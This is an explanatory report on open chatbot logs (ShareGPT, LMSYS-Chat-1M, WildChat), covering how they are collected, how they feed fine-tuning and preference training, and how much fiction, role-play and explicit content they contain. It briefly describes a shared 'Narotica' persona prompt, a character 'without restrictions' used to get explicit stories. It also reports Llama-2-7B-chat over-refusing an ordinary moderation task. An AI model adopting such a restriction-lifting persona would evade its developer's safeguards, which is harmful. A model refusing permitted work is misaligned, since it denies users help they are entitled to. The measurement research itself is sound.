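# Role-play and sexual content in open chat logs, and the models trained on them

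## What are open chat logs, and how do they become training data?

An open chat log is a published collection of conversations between real people and chatbots. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic hold far larger collections but keep them private, so researchers and hobbyists who want to see how people use chatbots, or to train their own, depend on a few public ones. The best known are ShareGPT, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

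Some of these logs contain a good deal of fiction, role-play (conversations in which the model speaks as a character or writes one with the user) and explicit content (text that describes sexual acts or aims to arouse). Whether a new model learns anything from this material depends first on whether its developer uses the users' requests, the chatbots' replies, or the users' verdicts on those replies.

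### How the three logs came about

In December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, the developers Steven Tey and Dom Eccleston released ShareGPT, a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a web page with its own link. Tey invited people to share their "wildest ChatGPT conversations", and one of the most popular early pages was the start of a Harry Potter text game, according to *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* (2022).

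Other people made the data sets by scraping ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced the chatbot of that name, describes how researchers from Berkeley and other universities gathered about 70,000 conversations through the site's public interface and trained the chatbot on them. They had no plan to release that file. Other scrapes did become public. *Dataset Card for ShareGPT90K*, on Hugging Face, a site where people publish models and data, describes one that grew from about 52,000 conversations to 90,000, all collected before the interface closed. So "ShareGPT" in a list of training data can mean any of several files, all made up of conversations that somebody thought worth showing to others.

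LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, then put its model and others on a free website that required no registration. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released a million conversations from the site, held with 25 models between April and August 2023. Visitors could talk to a single model, or put a question to two at once and vote for the better answer. The site's terms of use gave LMSYS permission to publish the conversations. Vicuna was the default model, and its 13-billion-parameter version alone accounts for 490,712 of them, compared with 7,304 for GPT-4. Nearly half the log therefore consists of conversations with a model that had itself learned to imitate ChatGPT, which makes the log a strange thing to imitate. The team left in unsafe conversations for safety research. It also left in duplicates, some of which scripts appear to have sent in batches.

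Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by running two chatbots on Hugging Face, one using GPT-3.5 and one using GPT-4. The team paid for access to OpenAI's models, and anyone could use the chatbots for free without an account. The GPT-4 service was suspended from July to October 2023 for budgetary reasons, and about three quarters of the conversations are with GPT-3.5. Visitors had to accept a data collection agreement, then click OK on a second box to agree that their data "may be published or shared". Before release, the team ran software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. They also replaced each IP address with a hash, a fixed code that lets researchers link conversations from the same address without seeing it.

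The WildChat team has kept collecting conversations. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) describes WildChat-4.8M as the largest public release, with conversations up to July 2025 and models as late as GPT-4.1-mini and o1. Despite its name, the public file has 3.2 million conversations, according to Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) in *ShareChat*. It contains only conversations that were not flagged as toxic, according to *Worth the Wait?*, so any explicit content counted in it will mostly be what the classifiers missed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, also found huge spikes late in the period, made up of requests with identical templates for jobs such as translation. They think these came from programs using the free service, and they limited their main analysis to conversations before September 2024.

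| Log | Period | Conversations | Users, by IP address | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | from December 2022 | 94,145 in the copy that Zhao and colleagues counted | unknown | ChatGPT |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 210,479 | 25 models, mostly Vicuna |
| WildChat, first release | April 2023 to May 2024 | 1,039,785 | 204,736 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| WildChat-4.8M, public version | April 2023 to July 2025 | 3,199,860 | 1,833,730 | OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to o1 |

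The conversation and user counts in the last row come from Yan and colleagues. They also revived ShareGPT's method, collecting 142,808 conversations from links that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public.

### What a record contains

Here is an invented conversation in roughly the form that LMSYS-Chat-1M uses.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Conversation ID | 00417 |
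| Model | vicuna-13b |
| Language | English |
| Turns | 1 |
| Prompt | Pretend you are a lighthouse keeper in 1890. I have just knocked on your door in a storm. |
| Reply | Good heavens, you're soaked through. Come in, quickly, and mind the step. There's soup on the stove, though I can't promise it's any good. |
| Flags on the prompt | sexual: no; harassment: no; hate: no; violence: no; self-harm: no |
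| Flags on the reply | sexual: no; harassment: no; hate: no; violence: no; self-harm: no |

A longer conversation has more prompts and replies in the same record. WildChat's records also include the time of the conversation, the hashed IP address, the exact version of the model and its sampling settings, according to *RAW* (2026). LMSYS-Chat-1M has no times or user identifiers, so a researcher can't tell whether a thousand similar stories came from one person or many.

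The lighthouse conversation is role-play, but no field marks role-play or refusals. Counting them requires a person or a program to read the text.

### Two kinds of training

Developers start from a base model, which has learned from a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). If someone types a question into such a model, it may well carry on with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns it into something that answers. The developer shows it example prompts with example replies and adjusts its weights to make those replies more probable. In one line, the training minimises

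$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

where *x* is the prompt together with any earlier conversation, *y*₁ to *y*ₜ are the tokens of the example reply up to position *t* (the whole reply has *T* of them), and *p* is the probability that the model, with weights *θ*, gives to each token once it has seen everything before it. If the model gave the next logged token a probability of one half, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At one in a hundred it adds 4.6, and the weights move further. Nothing in the formula concerns what the reply is about. A polite apology for being unable to help and a paragraph of erotica are both just tokens to make more likely.

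What a model learns from a chat log depends on which tokens count toward the training loss. For Vicuna, LMSYS computed the loss only on the chatbot's replies and used the user's messages as context. A model trained this way learns to respond to explicit requests rather than write them, so if the logged chatbot mostly declined, the model learns to decline. Some developers train on the users' messages. Ai2, the institute behind WildChat, has released a model that predicts both the user's prompts and the assistant's replies. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained a model on WildChat's user messages alone, to simulate users for training and testing assistants.

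Preference training needs two replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. The developer then adjusts the model to make the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that fine-tuning works token by token towards one particular answer, while preference training compares whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid. The older method first trains a separate "reward model" to predict people's choices, then trains the chatbot to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), now a common method, skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. Both methods normally follow a round of SFT.

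### Three ways to use a log

**Copying the logged replies** is the simplest method, and it was the first. Vicuna was made this way, with about $300 in computing costs for the 13-billion-parameter version. Zhao and colleagues made WildLlama the same way, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 on the WildChat conversations they had up to July 2023. On MT-bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, they reported 6.35 for WildLlama, 6.13 for Vicuna and 6.26 for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. These are respectable scores for models fine-tuned only on another chatbot's replies. But the copied replies also include that chatbot's refusals and any explicit scenes it agreed to write.

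**Regenerating the replies** means keeping the users' prompts and replacing the logged answers with new ones from another model. Zheng and colleagues suggested this for LMSYS-Chat-1M because so many of its answers came from weak models. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, did it on a large scale, running WildChat's conversations through more than 50 open models. They then fine-tuned the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 250,000 conversations at a time, changing only which model had written the replies. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed reference model, the win rate ranged from 13% with replies from Cohere's Command R+ to 41% with replies from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, hardly changed.

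The choice of model to write the replies changes a lot about how the trained model answers, even when the prompts come from the same log. None of the nine benchmarks that Feuer and Hegde used measured refusals, but the choice should affect refusals too. If GPT-3.5 went along with a request for an erotic story and the new model declines it, the same prompt becomes an example of refusing. We can therefore learn rather little from the share of explicit requests in a log alone about a model whose developer regenerated the answers.

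**Using the votes** is the third way, but most of the logged conversations don't include any. Visitors to the LMSYS site voted between pairs of answers, but LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't include those votes. LMSYS published a much smaller set of 33,000 conversations that does. WildChat's users talked to one model at a time and didn't rate the answers. Where votes exist, the winning and losing answers can be used as a pair for preference training. If someone asks for a love scene and one model writes it while the other refuses, they will presumably vote for the scene. Training on the votes could therefore make a model less likely to refuse, even if the log contains many refusals.

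Users' votes can also help select which conversations to train a model on. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 39,000 conversations with open models, chosen by users' votes, and another on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The first copy scored 5.86 on MT-bench and the second 6.03. They attributed the first copy's lower score to the quality of the open models' answers, which is plausible, but that copy was also trained on little more than half as much text.

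Much preference training that draws on these logs doesn't use votes. The developer takes the prompts, has several models answer them, and has another model pick the best answer. This report counts that as a form of regeneration, because the log supplies only the prompts and the answers the model learns from come from other models.

### Refusals, flags and the errors in counting them

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. A model's refusal rate is the share of a set of harmful or disallowed requests that it declines. Models also decline requests they shouldn't, which is called over-refusal. Zheng and colleagues observed this when they asked several models to sort messages into categories such as hate and violence, an ordinary moderation task. Llama-2-7B-chat refused nearly every item and scored approximately zero.

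The flags in a record come from moderation classifiers, programs that read a message and score it for sexual content, hate, harassment, violence or self-harm. LMSYS used OpenAI's Moderation API. Zhao and colleagues used that and Detoxify, an open-source program. Counts based on these flags depend on the cut-off score and on whether they are counts of messages or conversations. Zhao and colleagues flagged a message once its Detoxify score passed 0.1, a low cut-off that catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. A conversation counts as toxic if any message in it has a flag, so rates per conversation are higher than rates per message.

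A classifier's precision is the share of its flags that are right, and its recall is the share of true cases that it finds. The classifiers used on these logs seem to have higher precision than recall. Among the WildChat user messages flagged by OpenAI's classifier or Detoxify, only 36% were flagged by both. Zhao and colleagues checked by hand messages that only one had flagged, and found that most deserved it. If all of them did, OpenAI's classifier found at most 58% of the toxic messages, and Detoxify at most 78%. Zheng and colleagues also suspected low recall, and their printed examples of messages that OpenAI's classifier missed include a plain request for chapter ideas for an erotic story.

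Newer studies often use a language model to classify conversations. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini the opening exchanges of WildChat's English conversations and asked whether the user wanted fiction, and whether it was explicit. They then labelled 300 conversations themselves to check the model's answers. The model had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.94 for fiction, but only 0.84 and 0.69 for explicit content. It therefore misses more explicit conversations than it wrongly adds, and its total is about 18% too low. That estimate is rough, because a random sample of 300 would contain only about thirty explicit conversations, and classifying three of them differently would change the recall by ten points.

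## How much of the logs is role-play, sexual or toxic?

Gupta and colleagues studied all 573,453 English conversations in WildChat's first release and found that about a third ask for fiction and about a tenth ask for explicit content. The best-known figures for the other two logs are much lower. They come from OpenAI's moderation classifier, which flagged 5.4% of LMSYS-Chat-1M's conversations and 0.16% of ShareGPT's user messages. The logs do differ, but the figures also count different things.

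### Fiction and explicit requests in WildChat

Gupta and colleagues counted 195,271 fiction conversations, or 34%. They defined fiction as anything imaginative or speculative, so the total includes scripts, role-play and alternate histories as well as ordinary stories. Fan fiction, which borrows characters or settings from existing works, makes up 49% of the total. One user asked GPT-4 for a scene from the video game *Persona 4* in which two characters reveal that they are evil and devoted to each other, with new outfits for both, and GPT-4 wrote a short screenplay.

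Explicit requests appear in 57,724 conversations, or 10% of the total. Of these, 52,231 (about 90%) are also fiction, and they make up 27% of all the fiction in the log. A developer who removed all the fiction would therefore also remove most of the explicit requests.

For these numbers, the team first excluded conversations containing words that suggest something other than fiction, such as "python", "cover letter" and "email". This presumably also removed story requests that happened to mention an email. OpenAI's o4-mini then read the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation, along with written definitions and one worked example, in which a user asks what would have happened if Arya, from *Game of Thrones*, had been a lady. The team instructed the model to lean towards inclusion when unsure, and to mark a conversation as explicit if the user tried to get erotic content, even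 if the chatbot didn't comply. The 10% is therefore a share of requests, many of which the chatbots may have declined.

All three authors had labelled the 300 test conversations, so they could also measure how far they agreed with one another. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It came to 0.90 for fiction, 0.82 for fan fiction and 0.80 for explicit content, so even careful readers differ somewhat over what counts as explicit. Since o4-mini missed more explicit conversations than it wrongly added, we can correct its total by multiplying by its precision and dividing by its recall:

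$$57{,}724 \times \frac{0.84}{0.69} \approx 70{,}300$$

That would raise the explicit share from 10% to roughly 12%. The same correction moves fiction only from 34% to 35%.

The team also did a simple search for the words "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene", which found 200,334 conversations, or 35%. The similar totals are weak confirmation because the two methods overlapped by only about half. The search picked up programming scripts and missed stories that used none of the four words. The hand-labelled sample is much better evidence that the 34% is about right.

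*The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower share in the larger log. It used the open model Qwen3.5-9B to pick out requests for stories among English prompts of at least 20 words in the full version of WildChat-4.8M. The model picked 275,635 of 2,560,447 prompts, or 10.8%. In a hand-labelled sample of 100 prompts, it missed no story requests, but 22% of its picks were wrong, so the true share may be nearer 8%.

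Several things could explain the drop from 34%. Deshmukh and colleagues counted single prompts rather than conversations, and "story" is a narrower category than "imaginative or speculative". The later traffic also includes the bulk template requests that Hicke and Tomlinson found, which would lower fiction's share. The larger log covers the whole period of the first release plus another fourteen months, yet Deshmukh and colleagues found only about 40% more story prompts in it than Gupta and colleagues found fiction conversations in the first release. Fiction probably grew more slowly than the rest of the log, although the narrower definition must account for some of this.

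The two studies agree better on explicit content. Deshmukh and colleagues used a second model, Google's gemma-4-31B, which marked 8.5% of WildChat as explicit, compared with 10% in the earlier study. Among the story prompts, it marked 43.5%, compared with 27% earlier. Their definition includes fetish material and body humour as well as sex, and their model missed less explicit content, with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.97 on 100 hand-labelled prompts.

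The median reply to these story prompts is 450 words long, while Gupta and colleagues put the average reply in WildChat at 385. Fine-tuning sums the loss over every token of a reply, so stories probably have somewhat more influence on training than their share of the log suggests.

In 2024 Jeremy Merrill and Rachel Lerman of *The Washington Post* examined nearly 200,000 English conversations from WildChat and used nearly 40,000 in their final analysis, according to a passage quoted in beSpacific's *What do people really ask chatbots?*. They sorted a random sample of 458 queries and put 21% under creative writing and role-play, the largest category, as the programmer Simon Willison reports in *What do people really ask chatbots?*. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points either way. In about 7% of conversations, users tried to get sexual content, according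 to VICE's *People Mostly Use AI for Homework Help and Erotic Fiction*.

The WildChat paper (Zhao et al.) gives a much larger figure, putting 61.9% of prompts in a category called "assisting/creative writing". That category is broad enough to include help with an essay or a work email, so the figure doesn't show how much of the data is fiction.

### What the moderation flags count

Zhao and colleagues ran two classifiers, Detoxify and one from OpenAI, on the messages in WildChat's first release. At least one of them flagged 10.46% of user messages, and both flagged 3.73%. The two classifiers detect different things. Detoxify's categories include insults, obscenity and threats, so it might flag a story in which a character swears a lot while OpenAI's classifier does not.

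Zhao and colleagues report that 88.51% of the user messages flagged by OpenAI's classifier are sexual. Their tables put the share at about 98%, since the classifier flagged 6.05% of user messages in total and the appendix gives 5.93% for sexual content. The 88.51% seems to come from an earlier version of the paper, *(InThe)WildChat* by Zhao, Ren and colleagues, which covered 652,139 conversations. That version gave the same 5.93% for sexual content but a total of 6.70%, and 5.93 divided by 6.70 is 88.5%. The team apparently updated the total for the final paper but not the breakdown. The 88.51% is therefore correct for the earlier collection, and the exact share for the full release is unknown.

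Even the correct version applies only to OpenAI's flags. In the same draft, Detoxify flagged 8.56% of user messages. Its breakdown by category is 4.81% for sexually explicit text, 2.95% for obscenity and 2.80% for insults. If that breakdown also covers user messages, only a little over half of Detoxify's flags are for sexual content.

Gupta and colleagues' figures also show this difference. At least one of the two classifiers flagged a message in 94,870 of the English conversations (17%), but o4-mini labelled only 57,724 conversations explicit. Even if all of those were flagged, about 37,000 of the flagged conversations (39%) would not be labelled explicit. Some of these will be explicit conversations that o4-mini missed, or that turned explicit after the third exchange. Others presumably contain violence, insults or swearing. Some sexual content also goes unflagged. Deshmukh and colleagues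 found many erotic prompts in the part of WildChat labelled non-toxic.

Flags are even more common in the larger log. *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M* reports that the public version, which leaves out flagged conversations, contains 3,199,860 of the full version's 4,743,336. That implies that about 32.5% of the conversations have a flag, nearly twice the rate for English in the first release. The larger log covers more years and this figure includes all languages, so it's hard to know what caused the rise. *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M-Full* adds that the team had already removed another 60,854 conversations that OpenAI's classifier flagged as sexual content involving minors, so every share for the larger log excludes them.

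Zheng and colleagues found that a classifier flagged 54,427 of the million conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, including 33,968 as sexual, 21,167 as harassment and 9,499 as violent. A conversation can fall into several categories, and the counts cover both the users' and the chatbots' messages. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) covers only the users' messages in the English part of the log, about 1.5 million of them. Of all these messages, 3.65% were flagged and 2.58% were flagged as sexual. The overall rate is close to the 3.08% that Zhao and colleagues had estimated from a small sample. First messages were flagged more often than later ones (4.03% against 3.25%), so many people seem to have arrived with such requests in mind.

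Most messages flagged for harassment in these logs are not hostile to the assistant. Zeng and colleagues compared OpenAI's harassment and hate flags with their own list of hostile phrases and found little agreement (a kappa of 0.12). They then had a language model check 223 messages that only OpenAI's classifier had flagged. Just 8.1% were hostile to the assistant, and most of the others asked it for toxic content, such as racist jokes. Of the messages that both methods flagged, about 35% were hostile to the assistant, and most of the rest were erotica and role-play full of swearing.

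Different versions of the same classifier can also disagree. Zheng and colleagues built a test from 110 messages that one version of OpenAI's classifier hadn't flagged, 25 of them harmless. The next version scored 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, while GPT-4 scored 0.71. Because the team chose messages that the older version had missed, 0.36 understates how well the newer one does on ordinary messages. But the test suggests that the flags in the log depend on when somebody ran the classifier. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 10,000 examples from real conversations with chatbots. Fine-tuning on it notably improved a baseline model's ability to detect toxic requests, so classifiers trained on other kinds of text probably miss things that are common in chat logs.

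ShareGPT has by far the lowest rate of flagged messages. In the draft's comparison, OpenAI's classifier flagged 0.16% of ShareGPT's user messages and 6.70% of WildChat's. The difference is probably real, since both were checked with the same classifier. A plausible reason is that ShareGPT's users chose which conversations to publish, and few people want to make their erotica public. The low rate is little guide to how much fiction ShareGPT contains, because a Harry Potter text game like the one that was popular on the site would normally not be flagged.

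### Why the figures differ

| Content | Share | Log | Unit | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction, including role-play | 34% | WildChat, first release, English | Conversations | o4-mini, after a word filter |
| Explicit requests | 10% | WildChat, first release, English | Conversations | o4-mini, after a word filter |
| Any toxicity flag | 17% | WildChat, first release, English | Conversations | OpenAI's classifier or Detoxify |
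| Any toxicity flag | 10.46% (3.73% from both) | WildChat, first release, all languages | User messages | OpenAI's classifier or Detoxify |
| Creative writing and role-play | 21% | WildChat | 458 sampled queries | Journalists' categories |
| Sexual requests | 7% | WildChat, English | Conversations | Journalists' analysis |
| Stories | 10.8% | WildChat-4.8M, English | Prompts of 20 words or more | Qwen3.5-9B |
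| Explicit content | 8.5% | WildChat-4.8M, English | Prompts | gemma-4-31B |
| Any toxicity flag | about 32.5% | WildChat-4.8M, all languages | Conversations | OpenAI's classifier or Detoxify |
| Any toxicity flag | 5.4% (3.4% sexual) | LMSYS-Chat-1M, all languages | Conversations | OpenAI's classifier |
| Any toxicity flag | 3.65% (2.58% sexual) | LMSYS-Chat-1M, English | User messages | OpenAI's classifier |
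| Any toxicity flag | 0.16% | ShareGPT | User messages | OpenAI's classifier |

The flagged share depends heavily on whether one counts messages or conversations. WildChat's conversations average about two and a half exchanges, or five messages. If 10% of messages were flagged at random, 41% of five-message conversations would contain at least one flagged message (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). The actual share in English is 17%, which is higher than the rate per message but far below 41%, because flagged messages tend to cluster in the same conversations.

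Classifying requests also gives different results from classifying wording. Gupta and colleagues used o4-mini to classify what the user wanted, so a politely worded request for an erotic story counts as explicit. A moderation classifier, which scores the text itself, may pass that request and then flag the story, or flag a pirate character's insults in a non-sexual conversation. The count of requests is more useful to a developer who plans to regenerate the replies, while one who plans to copy the logged replies needs to know what the chatbots wrote.

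A few people wrote most of WildChat's fiction. When Gupta and colleagues kept one conversation per user, the fiction share fell from 34% to 7.1%. If the *Post*'s narrower selection also removed many repeat requests, that could explain part of the gap between its 21% and their 34%.

### Role-play on its own

Most of these studies don't separate role-play from other fiction. Gupta and colleagues included it in their 34%, and the *Post* combined it with creative writing. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues sorted user prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 clusters by similarity of meaning, and had GPT-4 summarise the 100 prompts nearest the centre of each. Coding and software were the most common topics, and the team described three of the clusters as unsafe topics. These clusters roughly show what the log contains, but they are a poor measure of role-play. Each prompt goes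 into only one cluster, so a role-play about a murder trial might be grouped with legal questions. The team also dropped prompts shorter than 32 characters.

Deshmukh and colleagues used a model to label each story prompt as asking for prose, a script, role-play or narration. Prose was by far the most common. Across the formats, the model's labels had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.85. If prose accounts for more than half of the story prompts, role-play makes up at most about 5% of the English prompts they examined.

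That estimate probably misses a lot of role-play. The 20-word minimum would exclude a message like "I open the door and look inside", typed in the middle of a game. The estimate also counts only stories, so it may miss other role-play, such as practising for a job interview with the model as the interviewer.

Some role-play comes from ready-made prompts that people share online. The most common one in the draft version of WildChat tells the model that it is "Narotica", a character without restrictions, and asks for an explicit story in which the user decides what happens next. It appeared 3,903 times, from 211 IP addresses.

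## Who writes these requests, and are they typical of chatbot users?

A small group of people requested most of the fiction in WildChat. Gupta and colleagues estimate that 10,082 people asked for fiction in English, and that 2% of them had more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Those people, about 200 in all, averaged more than 750 fiction conversations each, while the others averaged fewer than four. More than half of the 10,082 asked only once. Because of these "power users", fiction falls from 34% of the English log to 7.1% when the team keeps one conversation per user.

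Nobody can repeat this calculation for LMSYS-Chat-1M or the ShareGPT files, which have no user identifiers.

### Counting people from IP addresses

WildChat had no accounts, so the only sign that two conversations came from the same person is a shared hashed IP address. Someone who uses the chatbot at home, in a café and at the library can therefore look like three people, and a whole household or university that shares an address can look like one person.

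Gupta and colleagues tried to correct the first error. They treated two addresses as one user if both were in the same state and had sent very similar prompts of more than 30 characters, which reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 people. They acknowledge that this can merge strangers who pasted in the same template. It also misses people who write about different things from each address, or who use a VPN that puts them in another state. False merges make the log look more concentrated than it is, and missed merges make it look less concentrated.

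Templates make it hard to tell how many people write these requests. Copies of a few circulating prompts, many of them sexual, recur thousands of times in WildChat. The most common one came from 211 addresses, an average of about 18 times each, so it seems many people found the same text and some used it repeatedly. Deshmukh and colleagues merged all addresses that had sent near-identical story prompts, regardless of location. They thought the simplest explanation was usually one person on several networks, but their rule could count everyone who used a popular template as a single "inferred user".

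The concentration was already there before Deshmukh and colleagues merged anything. At that point, their story prompts came from 14,404 addresses. The median address sent two prompts and the mean was 19, so a few addresses must have sent a great many.

### The same story, many times

Many of the power users ask for nearly the same thing each time. Gupta and colleagues grouped similar opening prompts and calculated each user's repetition rate as one minus the ratio of groups to conversations. A person whose 100 conversations fall into 15 groups has a rate of 85%. The rate averaged 42% among users with at least two fiction conversations, 69% among the top 2%, and 85% among the ten most prolific.

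The most prolific user started almost the same scene, based on the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*, thousands of times over several months. The prompts often broke off mid-sentence, and the chatbot continued them. Gupta and colleagues call such people "infinite story demanders". They call others "story cyclers", who move between several stories and return to them. One story cycler held more than 900 conversations in eleven months. The actor Matthew Broderick appears in more than 200 of them, and dozens are about a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to prevent her parents' forced marriage.

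Deshmukh and colleagues reconstructed how people revise their prompts. They grouped story prompts with similar openings, sorted each group by time, and linked every prompt to the earlier one it most resembled. This gave 24,291 "edit trees", which branch wherever someone went back to an old version and revised it differently. The median tree has three prompts and the largest has 1,811. One inferred user accounts for 5,560 trees, or 23%, although this user may be several people merged by mistake. The most common edits changed the plot.

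Users made 94.2% of their revisions in a different conversation from the prompt they were revising. A person who adjusts one story thirty times will therefore usually appear in the log as thirty fiction conversations. This is a large part of why the share is so high when each conversation counts equally.

People continue explicit stories for longer. Among users who wrote both kinds, explicit trees were 1.78 times as large as other trees. Retries after refusals could explain some of the difference, but among trees without refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as large. Role-play trees were rarer than prose trees, but they varied most in size and included some of the longest.

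Gupta and colleagues think that people often enjoy the variations themselves, rather than searching for one that satisfies them. The logs don't show whether this is right, since nobody asked the users. Deshmukh and colleagues found that long chains of revision led to stories only slightly more distinctive than the first attempt. This fits Gupta and colleagues' view, but it would also fit a frustrated user who never got what they wanted.

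### Counting conversations or counting people

A made-up log shows how a few people can produce such different totals. Suppose that it has 1,000 users. Twenty of them write 100 fiction chats each. The other 980 have four chats each, and 5% of those chats are fiction. The fiction share of all chats is

$$\frac{20 \times 100 + 980 \times 4 \times 0.05}{20 \times 100 + 980 \times 4} = \frac{2{,}196}{5{,}920} \approx 37\%$$

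If we instead pick one chat at random from each user, the expected share is

$$\frac{20 \times 1 + 980 \times 0.05}{1{,}000} = \frac{69}{1{,}000} \approx 7\%$$

Both figures are correct. The 37% describes the text in the log, so it matters to a developer who plans to train on all of it, including 2,000 chats written by twenty people. The 7% is a better guide to what a typical visitor wants, and a developer who prefers that mix can cap the number of conversations per user.

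Neither figure, including the 7.1% for WildChat, gives the share of users who ever ask for fiction. If the ordinary users' fiction chats are spread among them at random, about 19% of those users have at least one. Including the twenty heavy users brings the share to about 20%.

### Who uses a free chatbot with no login?

Even the figure that counts each user once describes only WildChat's users. Gupta and colleagues suggest that free access, without an account or the usual rate limits, may have attracted people with less money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. People with accounts have something to lose, so anonymity probably has some effect on sexual requests. But no study has offered the same people access both with and without an account, so the size of the effect is unknown.

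WildChat's users may also have made fewer such requests than they otherwise would, because they had agreed that their conversations might be published, and people often behave differently when they know they are being recorded. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They avoided the problem by paying 300 people to donate ChatGPT histories from before those people knew of the study. Health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%) were the most common topics in these histories.

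All the donors had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. In the full WildChat-4.8M, only 837 of 2.6 million users had done so, and nearly 95% had a single conversation. The donors had about six exchanges per conversation, compared with 2.6 for 300 of those 837 WildChat users. But people with a long history of erotic role-play may be unlikely to share it with researchers for $5, so the donations probably understate explicit content.

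Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They sorted users by how many days they were active and used GPT-4o-mini to label the topic of each conversation.

| Topic | Copilot, 1–10 days | Copilot, 26+ days | WildChat, 1–10 days | WildChat, 26+ days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% | 14.9% |
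| Programming and scripting | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Travel and tourism | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

On the whole, WildChat's users resemble Copilot's most active users more than its casual ones. Hicke and Tomlinson measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For topics, the divergence between WildChat and Copilot's most active group was 0.19, compared with 0.28 between WildChat and Copilot's least active group.

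Even among WildChat's least active users, the share of creative writing was about six times Copilot's, and it was lower among the most active users. Hicke and Tomlinson had already removed addresses with more than 161 conversations, along with those that seemed to belong to shared networks. These made up 0.2% of addresses but held 21% of the conversations in the public log, and they probably included many of the heaviest story writers. So a few heavy users can't fully explain the difference. WildChat seems to have attracted people who already wanted creative writing.

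Someone whose IP address kept changing would look like many light users, which would inflate the share in the least active group. Copilot was also built into a search engine, so its users are probably a poor guide to how much fiction people ask other chatbots for. Simple factual lookups made up 62% of its tasks at the start of the period and 49% at the end.

### What the companies report

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest public study of ChatGPT, used a program to classify a representative sample of messages from consumer accounts. Only 0.4% fell under "games and role play". That category includes treating the chatbot as an "AI girlfriend", according to De Vynck in *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

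This 0.4% is not directly comparable to WildChat's 34%, because the study counts fiction separately. In OpenAI's published list of the 24 labels the program could choose from, role-play comes under "self-expression", while fiction comes under "writing", along with editing, translation, personal writing, and a single label for arguments and summaries. Writing accounts for 28.1% of messages in the study. Subtracting editing (10.6 points) and translation (4.5) leaves 13.0% for the other three labels. Personal writing is the most common of these, so fiction can be at most half of the 13.0%, or 6.5%. Fiction and role-play together therefore make up no more than 6.9% of messages, and probably much less.

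The ChatGPT study counts messages, so people who send many of them have more influence on its figure than on WildChat's 7.1%, and the two figures are less comparable than they look. A better comparison is with WildChat figures that also count heavy users many times, such as the 34% of conversations or the 10.8% of longer prompts that ask for stories. By that comparison, ChatGPT's users seem to ask for less fiction than WildChat's.

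Another reason Gupta and colleagues distrust the company figures is that recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, despite plenty of other evidence that people use chatbots for it. They conclude that the companies aren't being entirely forthright, and note that the companies have little financial reason to be.

Erotica may be present in ChatGPT's traffic but counted under other labels, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. None of OpenAI's 24 labels concerns sexual content, so a program that follows them would presumably label an erotic story as fiction and an erotic scene with the chatbot as role-play. Those two labels cover a small share of the traffic, so if this is right, explicit content is a small share too. But readers can't tell how small, because OpenAI chose not to give sexual content its own label. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which continues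 the series up to September 2026, shows only broad topics, so it doesn't show whether role-play has grown.

The companies could also reply that their users are different. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users when the study came out, and most of them had presumably never heard of Hugging Face. The product may matter too, because people may not ask if they expect a refusal or worry about losing their account. Both replies are plausible and would explain a real difference between ChatGPT and WildChat without the companies having hidden anything.

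Games and role-play make up only 0.4% of ChatGPT messages, but that is still at least 10 million messages a day, about twice the number of conversations in the full version of WildChat-4.8M. This estimate uses the daily volume in the title of United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

### Role-play on other services

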